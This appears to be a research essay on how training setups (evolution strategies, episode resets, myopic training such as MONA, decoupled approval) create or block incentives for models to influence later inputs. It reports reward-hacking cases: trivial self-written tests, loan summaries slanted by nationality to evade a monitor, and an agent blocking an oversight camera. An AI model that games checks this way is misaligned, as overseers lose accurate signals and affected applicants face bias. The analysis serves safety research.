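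*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that evolution strategies could train models with billions of weights, which researchers had long assumed would be too inefficient. The method needed only 30 candidates at a time, whereas earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. On Countdown, a task in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, it raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights from 10% to 60.5%. The best reinforcement-learning method tested reached 32.5%. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) studies a version with more compact noise on models with up to 14 billion weights.

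The average update follows the gradient of performance, smoothed over the noise. It therefore includes the influence terms for any later inputs that the score covers, and setting the discount factor to zero doesn't reliably remove them. Suppose two candidates in the game cooperate 60% and 40% of the time, and each is scored on the sum of its immediate rewards over a long run. They average −0.2 and −0.3 per step, so the update favours cooperation. This happens because evolution strategies link one set of weights to the whole sum, whereas a myopic policy gradient links each action only to its own reward. To make evolution strategies myopic, a designer would have to score candidates on single steps, in situations that other weights had produced.

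Most of this work on language models uses prompts that the candidates can't affect. Qiu and colleagues scored complete answers to given questions, and *DART-ES* (2026) averages each candidate's reward over a given batch. The words a candidate writes become part of its later inputs, but ordinary reinforcement learning with one score per answer also rewards the influence of those words on later ones.

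*Agentic ESOpt* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to agents that act over many turns. Each candidate keeps the same noise for a whole task and is scored on the total result, so it gets credit for observations that its earlier actions helped to produce. The success rate of a model with 27 billion weights on web-browsing tasks rose from 29.5% to 36.2%. Designers usually want this kind of influence within a task. But if each candidate dealt with the same people for weeks before being scored, the method would also credit it for changing those people.

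Qiu and colleagues report that evolution strategies exploited flaws in the reward less than reinforcement learning did. They attribute this to the method improving a whole distribution of candidates, which is harder to do by exploiting a flaw. That advantage may not extend to influence over inputs, and smoothing can even reveal an incentive that an ordinary gradient doesn't capture.

Suppose, in the prediction test, the first target has a variance of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, and each candidate's score covers a long run. Even when the second guess starts at zero, about 2% of candidates guess above 0.5 and make the first target predictable. Because these candidates score higher, the average guess rises until it settles at about 0.66. With a standard deviation of 0.1, almost no candidate guesses above 0.5, and the average stays close to zero.

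### A second-order effect of consecutive updates

Even a single learner's consecutive updates have an effect that can't come from one update alone. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, analysed it for Reptile, a method that trains a model on one task for several steps and then moves the original weights part of the way towards the result. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the gradients for two batches of data at the starting weights. The first update moves the weights by −α*g*₁, where α is the learning rate, so the gradient at the second update is approximately

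$$g_2 - \alpha H_2\,g_1$$

*H*₂ contains the second derivatives of the second loss. If the two batches are equally likely to come in either order, *H*₂*g*₁ is on average half the gradient of the dot product *g*₁ · *g*₂. Training subtracts the gradient, so the extra term moves the weights in the direction that increases the dot product. The two gradients then tend to agree more, so a step on one batch is more likely to help with the other. Nichol and colleagues point out that ordinary gradient descent on successive batches does this automatically.

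The effect is small over short runs. For *k* steps, the coefficient of the extra term is α(*k* − 1)/2 times that of the ordinary gradient, which is 0.0045 for ten steps at a learning rate of 0.001. The effect also depends on the size of the second derivatives, and the approximation holds only when α*k* is small. In *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, Rosca and Deisenroth (2023) derive a version for batches in a known order. They note that larger gradients can also increase the dot product, though another term in their result favours smaller gradients.

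These derivations treat the batches as given, so the extra term doesn't include influence on inputs. If the weights at the first step affect the data at the second, the second gradient uses the changed data, but *H*₂ still measures only how the loss responds to the weights that make the present prediction. A term that included this influence would also need to measure how the earlier weights changed the data and how that change affected the loss. The argument from random order also fails in this case, because a batch that helped produce the next one can't change places with it.

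In the game, the average gradient favours defection whatever the weights, so successive average gradients are already aligned, and the agent still learns to defect. More generally, aligning gradients more closely can strengthen transfer between steps, but it doesn't direct that transfer towards decisions that improve later inputs.

Rosca and Deisenroth also analyse two learners whose losses depend on each other's weights, such as a network that generates images and another that scores them. Each learner's modified loss contains an extra term that depends on the other's last update. But that update is held fixed, so neither learner gets credit for changing how the other learns.

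## What do resets between episodes cut?

Whichever training method the designer uses, a reset breaks only the links between steps that run through whatever it restores. A stop-gradient keeps a link out of the gradient but doesn't break it, so an outer loop can still reward a learner for what passes along it.

### Four things to reset

| What returns to its starting state | Effect on influence terms between episodes | Effect on transfer between episodes |
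|---|---|---|
| Environment | removes those that run through the environment | none |
| Learner's memory | removes those that run through memory | none |
| Optimiser's running averages | none | removes a small remainder |
| Weights | none | removes it, along with what the learner has learned |

If the designer resets only the environment or only the memory, one episode can still influence the next through the other. A recommender might start each day with an empty memory but serve readers whose tastes it changed yesterday. A language-model agent might get a fresh copy of a website but keep its notes from the last attempt. If the designer resets both and nothing else carries over, every influence term between episodes is zero.

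The weights still cross the boundary, so transfer couples separate episodes just as it couples steps within one.

The third row of the table concerns the optimiser, the program that turns gradients into updates. A popular optimiser called Adam doesn't apply each new gradient *g* alone. It keeps a running average *m*:

$$m_{\text{new}} = \beta m + (1-\beta)\,g$$

With a common setting of β = 0.9, 10% of a gradient goes into the first update, 9% into the next, 8.1% into the one after, and so on. (Adam also rescales each update, but that doesn't matter here.) Gradients from the end of one episode therefore keep moving the weights during the next. Setting *m* to zero at the boundary discards their remaining contributions, about nine gradients' worth in total, but leaves the updates already made in the weights.

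Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, tested this kind of reset for a different purpose. Their agents learned Atari games by training towards targets that came partly from a frozen copy of their own network. The copy was replaced every 8,000 updates by default, which changed the loss each time. Just before a replacement, the running average of gradients and the latest gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.389, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Just after it, the similarity was −0.002, so the old gradients no longer indicated the direction of the new one. Clearing the averages at each replacement improved the agents' scores at every replacement interval tested except one update. Because the agents kept their weights, this reset does little to separate one period of training from another.

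Restoring the weights after every episode would remove transfer, but it would also prevent the learner from improving from one episode to the next. The influence terms would remain, because a recommender with fixed weights can still change its readers' tastes on Monday and then serve those changed readers on Tuesday.

### Resetting the game every few steps

In the game against one's past self, cooperating takes ½ from the present reward and adds 1 to the next one. Suppose that the game restarts every *H* steps, and that a coin toss stands in for the missing "last action" at each new start. A learner that cooperates with probability *p* then has an average reward per step of

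$$\bar r = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} + (H-1)p}{H} - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\qquad \frac{d\bar r}{dp} = \frac{H-1}{H} - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The fraction (*H* − 1)/*H* appears because a cooperation on the last step of an episode has no next step to improve.

| Steps per episode, *H* | Myopic gradient | Total derivative | Average reward if it always cooperates | Average reward if it always defects |
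|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.17 | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| 10 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| No resets | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

A plain myopic learner defects in every row, so resets aren't needed to make it defect. An outer loop that compares whole learners by their average reward follows the total derivative. It favours defectors when episodes last one step, neither type when they last two, and cooperators when they last longer. At ten steps, the resets remove only a fifth of the advantage that cooperators would have without them.

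The total derivative can also be written as ½ − 1/*H*, which has the same form as the earlier result for an outer loop that sums the rewards from an interval of *T* steps. In that case, the last cooperation improved a reward that the outer loop didn't count, whereas here the reset means there is no such reward.

Resets weaken the Q-learner's misleading averages in the same way. Without resets, the average for cooperating exceeded the average for defecting by −½ + *c*, where *c* measured how well the present action predicted the last one. A random start breaks that connection on one step in every *H*, so *c* shrinks by the factor (*H* − 1)/*H*. Two-step episodes would reduce *c* in the earlier example from 0.81 to about 0.41, and defecting would correctly look better. With three-step episodes, *c* would be 0.54, and cooperating would still look slightly better.

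How short an episode must be to cut off the benefit of cooperating depends on how quickly the environment responds. If the benefit arrived five steps later instead of one, the total derivative would be (*H* − 5)/*H* − ½ for episodes longer than five steps. Episodes of five steps or fewer would cut off the benefit completely, and an outer loop would favour cooperation only in episodes longer than ten steps.

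These figures assume a learner that must behave the same way at every step. Each of the first *H* − 1 steps pulls towards cooperation with strength ½, and the last step pulls equally strongly towards defection. A learner that could see how much time was left, and got full credit for later rewards, would cooperate until the final step and then defect. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2017) reports something similar in a simulated one-legged robot learning to hop forwards. When its input included the remaining time, the robot learned to throw itself forward at the end of the episode. This gained distance, and the fall that followed didn't reduce its reward because the episode was over.

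### Giving the consequences to another learner

A designer can't reset a reader's tastes the way they can restart a simulation, but it may be possible to keep a learner away from the readers it has changed. Context swapping, the method that kept all of Krueger and colleagues' Q-learners from settling into cooperation, works this way. They use as many copies of the environment as learners. After every step, each learner moves to the next copy, so the benefit of any cooperation stays in the copy it left.

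If a learner cooperates with probability *p*, and the previous learner in that copy with probability *q*, the learner's expected reward is

$$q - \tfrac{1}{2}p - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A higher *p* now lowers the learner's reward without any benefit to it, and raises a competitor's reward, which puts the cooperator at a further disadvantage when population-based training compares the two. The method needs more learners than steps between comparisons. Otherwise, a learner could return to a copy it had already changed since the last comparison.

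Context swapping also reduced the unwanted behaviour under population-based training, almost to the level of plain learners in both toy tests. The exceptions were small populations with short intervals between comparisons. With ten learners and a comparison after every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The method did not work in the simulated news site. It made no significant difference to how fast or how far the audience changed under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly slowed the recommenders' learning. Krueger and colleagues consider it unsuitable there because the copies of the site drift apart, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in the next.

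The reward formula also suggests that context swapping depends on the learners having different weights, though these experiments did not test this. If every learner has the same weights, *q* equals *p*, the expected reward is ½*p* − ½ again, and the total derivative returns to +½, because each learner inherits the consequences of another that behaves exactly as it does. Q-learners that shared a single table of averages would have the same problem, because the last action would again reflect their own recent preference.

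An outer loop could favour cooperation even if successive learners are only partly similar. If a learner whose *p* is 0.1 above average tends to follow one whose *q* is 0.06 above average, the learner loses 0.05 by cooperating more but gains 0.06 from its predecessor. The outer loop would therefore still favour it.

This matters because a company often serves all its users with one model. If an outer loop compared this month's model with last month's, moving users between copies of the same model would not remove that model's effect on users from the comparison. Each model would still be scored on users that its own copies had changed.

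### Memory that crosses the boundary

Sometimes a designer wants one episode to help the next. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks on trials of several episodes in the same environment. The environment returned to a starting state after each episode, but the network's hidden state carried over until a new trial began. Training maximised the total reward over the trial.

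In one test, the network had to find a target in a maze using visual input. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.04 per step. The maze and the target's position stayed the same for two episodes, so the best strategy was to search efficiently in the first and go straight to the target in the second. In small mazes that the network had not trained on, successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. The weights did not change between episodes, so the improvement must have come from memory. These figures come from the best of several training runs, and even that network sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again.

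The shorter routes show that the network used its memory, but they don't show that it gave up reward in the first episode to do better in the second. Its training would have rewarded doing so, however. Ignoring discounting, five extra steps of looking around lower the first episode's reward by 0.2, but they increase the total over both episodes if they save more than five steps in the second. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximising reward over several episodes implicitly encourages exploration.

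Duan and colleagues changed two things at once by carrying memory over between episodes and adding up rewards across them. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use a separate discount factor to control how much rewards from later episodes count. Their language-model agent has up to three attempts at a task. Each attempt starts from the same state, but the agent can read a record of its earlier attempts and its own written reflections on them. With a discount factor of 0.6 between attempts, an action in the first attempt gets credit for 60% of the reward in the second and 36% of that in the third.

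If some exploration lowers the expected reward of the first attempt by 0.10 and raises that of the second by 0.20, and the second attempt's reward is multiplied by a factor of 0.6, the exploration's total value is −0.10 + 0.6 × 0.20 = +0.02, so training favours it. With a factor of 0.4, the value would be −0.02, and training would discourage it. With a factor of zero, actions would get no credit for rewards in later attempts, although the memory would still carry over from one attempt to the next.

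Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of independent attempts, this method improved performance by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. *MAGE* (2026) applies the same idea to games against an opponent who stays the same for several episodes. Its training uses the reward from the final episode, so an agent can earn credit for what it learned about the opponent in earlier episodes.

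### Rewards beyond the reset

Even when a reset restores everything except the weights, training may reward actions for what would have happened afterwards. Many reinforcement learners estimate the value of each situation, meaning the total reward they expect from that point on. When an episode reaches its time limit, the program can add the estimated value of the final situation, *s*′, to the last reward:

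$$r + \gamma\, v(s')$$

Pardo and colleagues recommend this when the time limit exists only to give the learner more varied experience. They trained the hopping robot this way on episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. Without the added value, training would have treated the time limit as the end of the task.

In the game, this can completely undo a reset. Suppose episodes last one step and the value estimate depends on the last action. Because the starts are random, the learner can learn that a start after cooperation is worth 1 more than a start after defection. With γ = 0.9, it credits each cooperation with −0.5 + 0.9 = +0.4 and learns to cooperate, even though the reset removes the benefit every time. With γ = 0, the added value disappears, so a myopic learner still defects.

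Two training programs can therefore reset the environment at the same moment and still count rewards over different spans of time. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported that the widely used Gym interface did not distinguish a time limit from a real ending such as a fall, and that popular training software ignored the distinction.

### The episode a designer has in mind

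The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, distinguishes two meanings of the word that a designer might confuse. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that the designer has decided to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the span of time after an action over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences. If training lasts six months, that span may be much shorter than six months but can't be longer, because no update can depend on anything that happens after training ends.

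Resets are one reason people assume that the episode a designer defines matches the incentivized episode. Carlsmith tests this assumption with an agent that chooses each day between +1 for itself and +10 for the next day's agent. The designer calls each day an episode. If training teaches the agent to give up the +1, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

As Carlsmith understands it, ordinary policy gradients teach the agent to keep the +1, but he isn't sure why. An agent that starts the day with a +10 does better than expected, and he wonders whether training might then reinforce the generous policy that led to the +10. But as in the game against one's past self, yesterday's generosity adds the same reward whichever choice the agent makes today, so on average the +10 doesn't reinforce either choice over the other.

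An outer loop can lengthen the incentivized episode. In another of Carlsmith's examples, 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each, with ordinary training along the way, and the designer keeps the agent that does best in the last game. This puts some pressure on agents to sacrifice earlier games if that helps them in the last one. The pressure could exist even if every game started from a clean state with an empty memory, because the weights carry over. An agent that tried unfamiliar strategies in the early games might lose more of those games but learn more, and so have better weights for the last one. The final comparison would reward this even though no gradient within a game would.

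The hopping robot is a harder case for Carlsmith's definition, which counts only consequences that occur before the update, not predicted ones. By this definition, the robot's incentivized episode was at most 200 steps long, but training rewarded it for ending each episode in a good position for steps that never took place. When a learner uses estimated values, a designer therefore has to consider how far ahead the estimates extend as well as when the episode ends.

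The incentivized episode also doesn't limit which goals a model may develop. Carlsmith argues that training on month-long episodes puts no more direct pressure on a model to develop goals about the distant future than training on five-minute ones. He still suspects that longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely, because the model practices reasoning about long-term consequences more, but he describes part of this intuition as very hazy.

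Confirming that a reset has separated two episodes requires checking the running system. An agent may leave files on a disk or entries in a cache that its successor can read. If a program chooses easier tasks after a failure, the result of one episode determines the start of the next, even if the program clears everything else. The evaluation group METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had shared a message board.

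One possible test is to freeze the weights, make the learner behave in one of two ways in the first episode, and compare what it encounters in the second over many runs. A consistent difference must then have come through the environment, the memory or the choice of task. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the test can miss a route that neither behaviour used.

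## How well does training each step on its own work in practice?

A myopic learner gets no credit for an action that pays off later, so a designer who wants it to handle long tasks has to supply the foresight in some other way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, get it from an overseer, which can be a person or another model. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent receives its immediate reward, *rᴵ*, plus an approval reward, *rᴬ*, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training favours the action *a* with the highest sum in the current situation *s*:

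$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a}\,\big[\,r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\,\big]$$

The program cuts each recorded episode into one-step episodes and trains on those as usual, so rewards from later steps don't count towards an action. In the language-model experiments, a step is a whole response, so the words in a response can get credit for improving the rest of it, but not for improving the next response.

Training each step on its own is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want, and the multi-step kind needs at least two steps that achieve little separately. The overseer only has to see no reason to prefer the first step of the hack to ordinary work, even if it doesn't recognise the hack.

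Farquhar and colleagues compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two that used language models, both methods received the same rewards, and the model used the same weights at both steps. The methods differed only in whether the second reward also trained the first step, so the comparison isolates the effect of the influence terms.

### Easy tests and slanted summaries

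In the first environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem, then writes code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The code's score is the fraction of those tests it passes, minus 0.002 per character. The model could already solve such problems, so it was prompted to be a bad programmer to leave room for training to improve it.

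After about 500 updates, ordinary reinforcement learning had taught the model to write one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, every test used a list that was already in order, and the code returned its input unchanged. This code is eight characters shorter than code that sorts, which reduces penalties by 0.016. The model's measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the good tests.

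In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects it after reading only the summary. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers generated the applications so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

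The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties. Its summaries didn't mention nationality, but they described the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's score dropped sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference to its score.

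### Blocking the camera

The third environment is a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent gains 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, with a limit of 50 moves. The designer wants only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects one going in. But the agent can block the camera with a box, then push both boxes into the hole. The approval reward reflects how well an agent that pushes in only one box would do from each position.

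Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final results from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released for agents with small neural networks:

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box, as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The policy learned to stop in about as many updates as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. The method can therefore remove the hack as well as keep agents from discovering it.

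The researchers then varied how many moves ahead the agent optimised. Agents with short horizons behaved as intended, while those with long enough horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but some horizons still gave good results without hacking. Making the camera take more boxes to block made longer horizons safe.

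A horizon of several steps couples the steps in another way. Suppose an agent always optimises the current reward and the next one. Its action at step 1 gets no direct credit for the reward at step 3. But the agent learns to choose its action at step 2 partly for the effect on step 3, and it has to take that action into account at step 1. The reward at step 3 can therefore still affect what the agent learns to do at step 1.

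### What the agent gives up

By design, MONA usually earns less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. This helped in the experiments because the measured reward was flawed, but it would be a drawback if the reward were sound. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, so an agent trained on human approval would probably not have learned to play it.

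The agent can still surpass its overseer. If the approval for each action is the value that an expert policy would go on to earn, an agent that always chooses the best-scoring action does at least as well as the expert. If the expert policy is optimal, so is the agent. Looking further ahead doesn't always help. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts only the first step or all three steps takes the first path, but one that counts two steps takes the second and ends up with a total of −91.

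### How hard did these experiments test transfer?

MONA removes the credit for later rewards but still uses the same weights for every step, so the code-writing updates also change how the model writes tests. If transfer alone tended to produce multi-step strategies, some of the MONA models might have learned to hack. None did, but this is stronger evidence in some environments than in others.

The programming task is a weak test of transfer between steps, because the first step's own reward probably discouraged the hack and transfer would have had to overcome that. David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, told the podcast host Filan (2025) that the scoring model probably favoured more thorough tests as well as correct ones, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. Such a reward would give the model no reason to avoid trivial tests, since they can be perfectly correct.

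The loan task is more informative. The penalties were close to zero, so the first step had little training signal of its own. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the results barely changed. The second step learned a lot. When both were given the MONA model's summaries, the trained model earned about twice as much as an untrained copy. Any systematic change in the summaries would therefore have come mostly from transfer, but the summaries stayed fairly neutral.

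But writing a summary and answering "accept" or "reject" are very different tasks, so training on one may hardly affect the other. The researchers didn't measure this effect. They also didn't train a version with separate weights for the two steps, which would have shown how much transfer contributed.

The training may also have been too weak. Filan pointed out that a summary might contain faint traces of nationality by accident, and that the second step's own reward would then train the model to use them. Lindner agreed that this might happen with stronger training or a model better at decoding. Decisions would then depend on nationality without any credit passing between the steps, so the score of 0.4 may partly reflect the limits of a model from 2024.

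The camera task has up to 50 moves, and many of its positions are alike, so transfer should be stronger there, but only in the runs with neural networks. The experiments with different horizons used a table with a separate value for each position, which rules out transfer. Even in the neural-network runs, the approval at each move came from a policy that gained nothing by blocking the camera. We therefore don't know what effect transfer would have over many similar steps with a less reliable overseer.

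A longer language-model task was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each could afford to outbid the other in half of them. Both could have gained by taking turns to win at a very low price. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tried such strategies but did not settle on one, and they ended up bidding competitively, just as agents trained with MONA did. The task therefore couldn't show whether MONA prevents a strategy that ordinary training would otherwise teach. Lindner said the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations, but language models were then too poor at long tasks for reinforcement learning to improve them much.

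### When the overseer is imperfect

MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen model, which made the loan decision, and used the resulting reward as the approval. The agent again learned to slant its summaries by nationality. Training was still myopic, but the approval for a summary now included the summary's effect on the later decision.

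The same thing could happen without running the later steps. If the overseer consulted a prediction market, traders might notice the slant in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the designer would object to how the agent earned it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that overseers judge whether a plan makes sense to them, rather than use the results the agent achieves.

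Heath replaced the near-perfect approval in the camera task with approval from learned classifiers, which estimated how likely a move was to be part of intended behaviour or of hacking. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath ran most configurations only once and trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that can barely push a box into the hole has little chance to cheat, so this doesn't show that learned approval is safe. Heath's check of the main result is also not an independent replication, because it did not retrain the original agents at full scale.

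### Is approval easier to get right than reward?

MONA faces Richard Ngo's objection that a myopic supervisor has to score each action by its likely long-term results. Suppose an agent emails a customer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the supervisor can score the email zero and wait for the reply, and training will pass the eventual reward back to the email. A myopic supervisor has to either judge the email before the reply arrives or wait and score it more accurately, which may reward the agent for a reply it obtained by manipulation.

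Approval and reward can also express the same goals. If *M*(*s*, *a*) is the approval for an action and *s*′ is the situation that follows, then a far-sighted learner with discount factor γ will prefer the same actions as a myopic learner trained on *M* if its reward is

$$R(s,a) = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Defenders of myopic training accept this, but argue that mistakes in approval do less damage. Suppose a flawed reward gives 10 points for disabling a camera, which takes five steps that each lose 0.1 points. An ordinary learner gains 9.5 points by carrying out the plan, so training reinforces all five steps. A myopic learner loses 0.1 points at each of the first four steps, so it won't take them unless the overseer also approves of them. A harmful plan succeeds only if the overseer makes several mistakes that all favor it.

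Ngo replies that these mistakes needn't be independent. An overseer who judges every step by the same mistaken forecast may approve them all. In an example Filan takes from Ngo, an AI system is writing a book, and the overseer approves the first paragraph because they expect the book to sell well. They don't realise that it would sell well because it was persuasive propaganda. Filan suggests that the most dangerous overseer is one who foresees the good result but not the bad way the agent would achieve it. An overseer who foresees neither has no reason to approve the first step, and one who foresees both would reject it. Lindner agrees that an overseer could foresee only the good result, but thinks this less likely than the other two cases.

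The experiments support both sides. Imperfect approval prevented hacking when it reflected only what the overseer could judge about the current step, but hacking returned when approval included the later result. The defence of approval is therefore strongest for tasks where an overseer can recognise a good step without knowing the outcome. Lindner thinks there are many such tasks, because he often recognises good research proposals that he would not have thought of himself. Filan proposed testing this directly by training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgments and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur.

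Lindner also expects these approval judgments to take more resources than myopic training saves in computation. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that accurate rewards for individual steps require expertise and careful annotation, and that every extra part of a reward gives the agent something new to exploit. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking in them.

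### Other ways to separate the steps

A designer worried about transfer could use separate weights for separate roles, with one model to write tests and another to write code, so that updating one would leave the other unchanged. But the test writer would still learn to write easy tests if its reward included the code's score. The loan task shows that separate weights don't prevent this, because the agent learned to influence a decision-maker whose weights were frozen.

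Two full models need twice the memory of one, and neither benefits from what the other learns. Freezing one large model and training a small set of extra weights for each role uses less memory. With either method, training on one step still affects other steps in the same role, so training on one loan summary changes how the model writes the next one.

Myopic training also doesn't stop an agent from tampering with the feedback on its current action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that addresses this by asking the overseer about a different action from the one the agent takes. The agent draws both actions independently from its policy, and the approval is used to update the policy only on the action the overseer was asked about.

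Suppose honest work deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 5 to whatever score the overseer enters. With ordinary approval, tampering scores 5 and work scores 1, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, an agent that tampers on 10% of steps adds an average of 0.5 to both scores. Work then scores 1.5 and tampering 0.5, which preserves the true difference. In the game against one's past self, past cooperation cancels out of the myopic gradient for the same reason. The protection is weaker if tampering raises only the scores for tampering. Those scores would then average five times the rate of tampering, so an agent that already tampered on more than 20% of steps would learn to tamper more.

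*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a third design, which lets an agent plan ahead but doesn't reward it for effects that pass through a "delicate" part of the world, such as a reader's tastes. The objective compares each action with a default action and counts only effects along permitted causal paths. The calculation treats the delicate part as if the agent had taken the default action.

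In the earlier recommender example, readers who develop a taste for inflammatory stories click on them 70% of the time instead of 40%, compared with 50% for calm stories. If the default is to show only calm stories, a path-specific objective scores inflammatory stories at 40% throughout, so the recommender gains nothing by changing readers' tastes. But the company needs a model of what readers would have clicked if their tastes had stayed the same, because it can't observe this once their tastes have changed.

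| Design | Credit for effects on later steps | Transfer between steps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONA | none, unless the approval includes it | remains | judging the future value of each step |
| Separate weights, trained on the final result | remains | none between roles | memory, and learning that roles could have shared |
| Separate weights with MONA | none, unless the approval includes it | none between roles | both of the above |
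| Decoupled approval | none, unless the approval includes it | remains | judging actions the agent did not take |
| Path-specific objective | none through the protected part of the world | remains | a causal model of that part |

An outer loop can still reward influence under any of these designs. If the developer trains several loan models with MONA and keeps the one with the highest total reward, the choice will favour any model whose summaries happen to reveal nationality.
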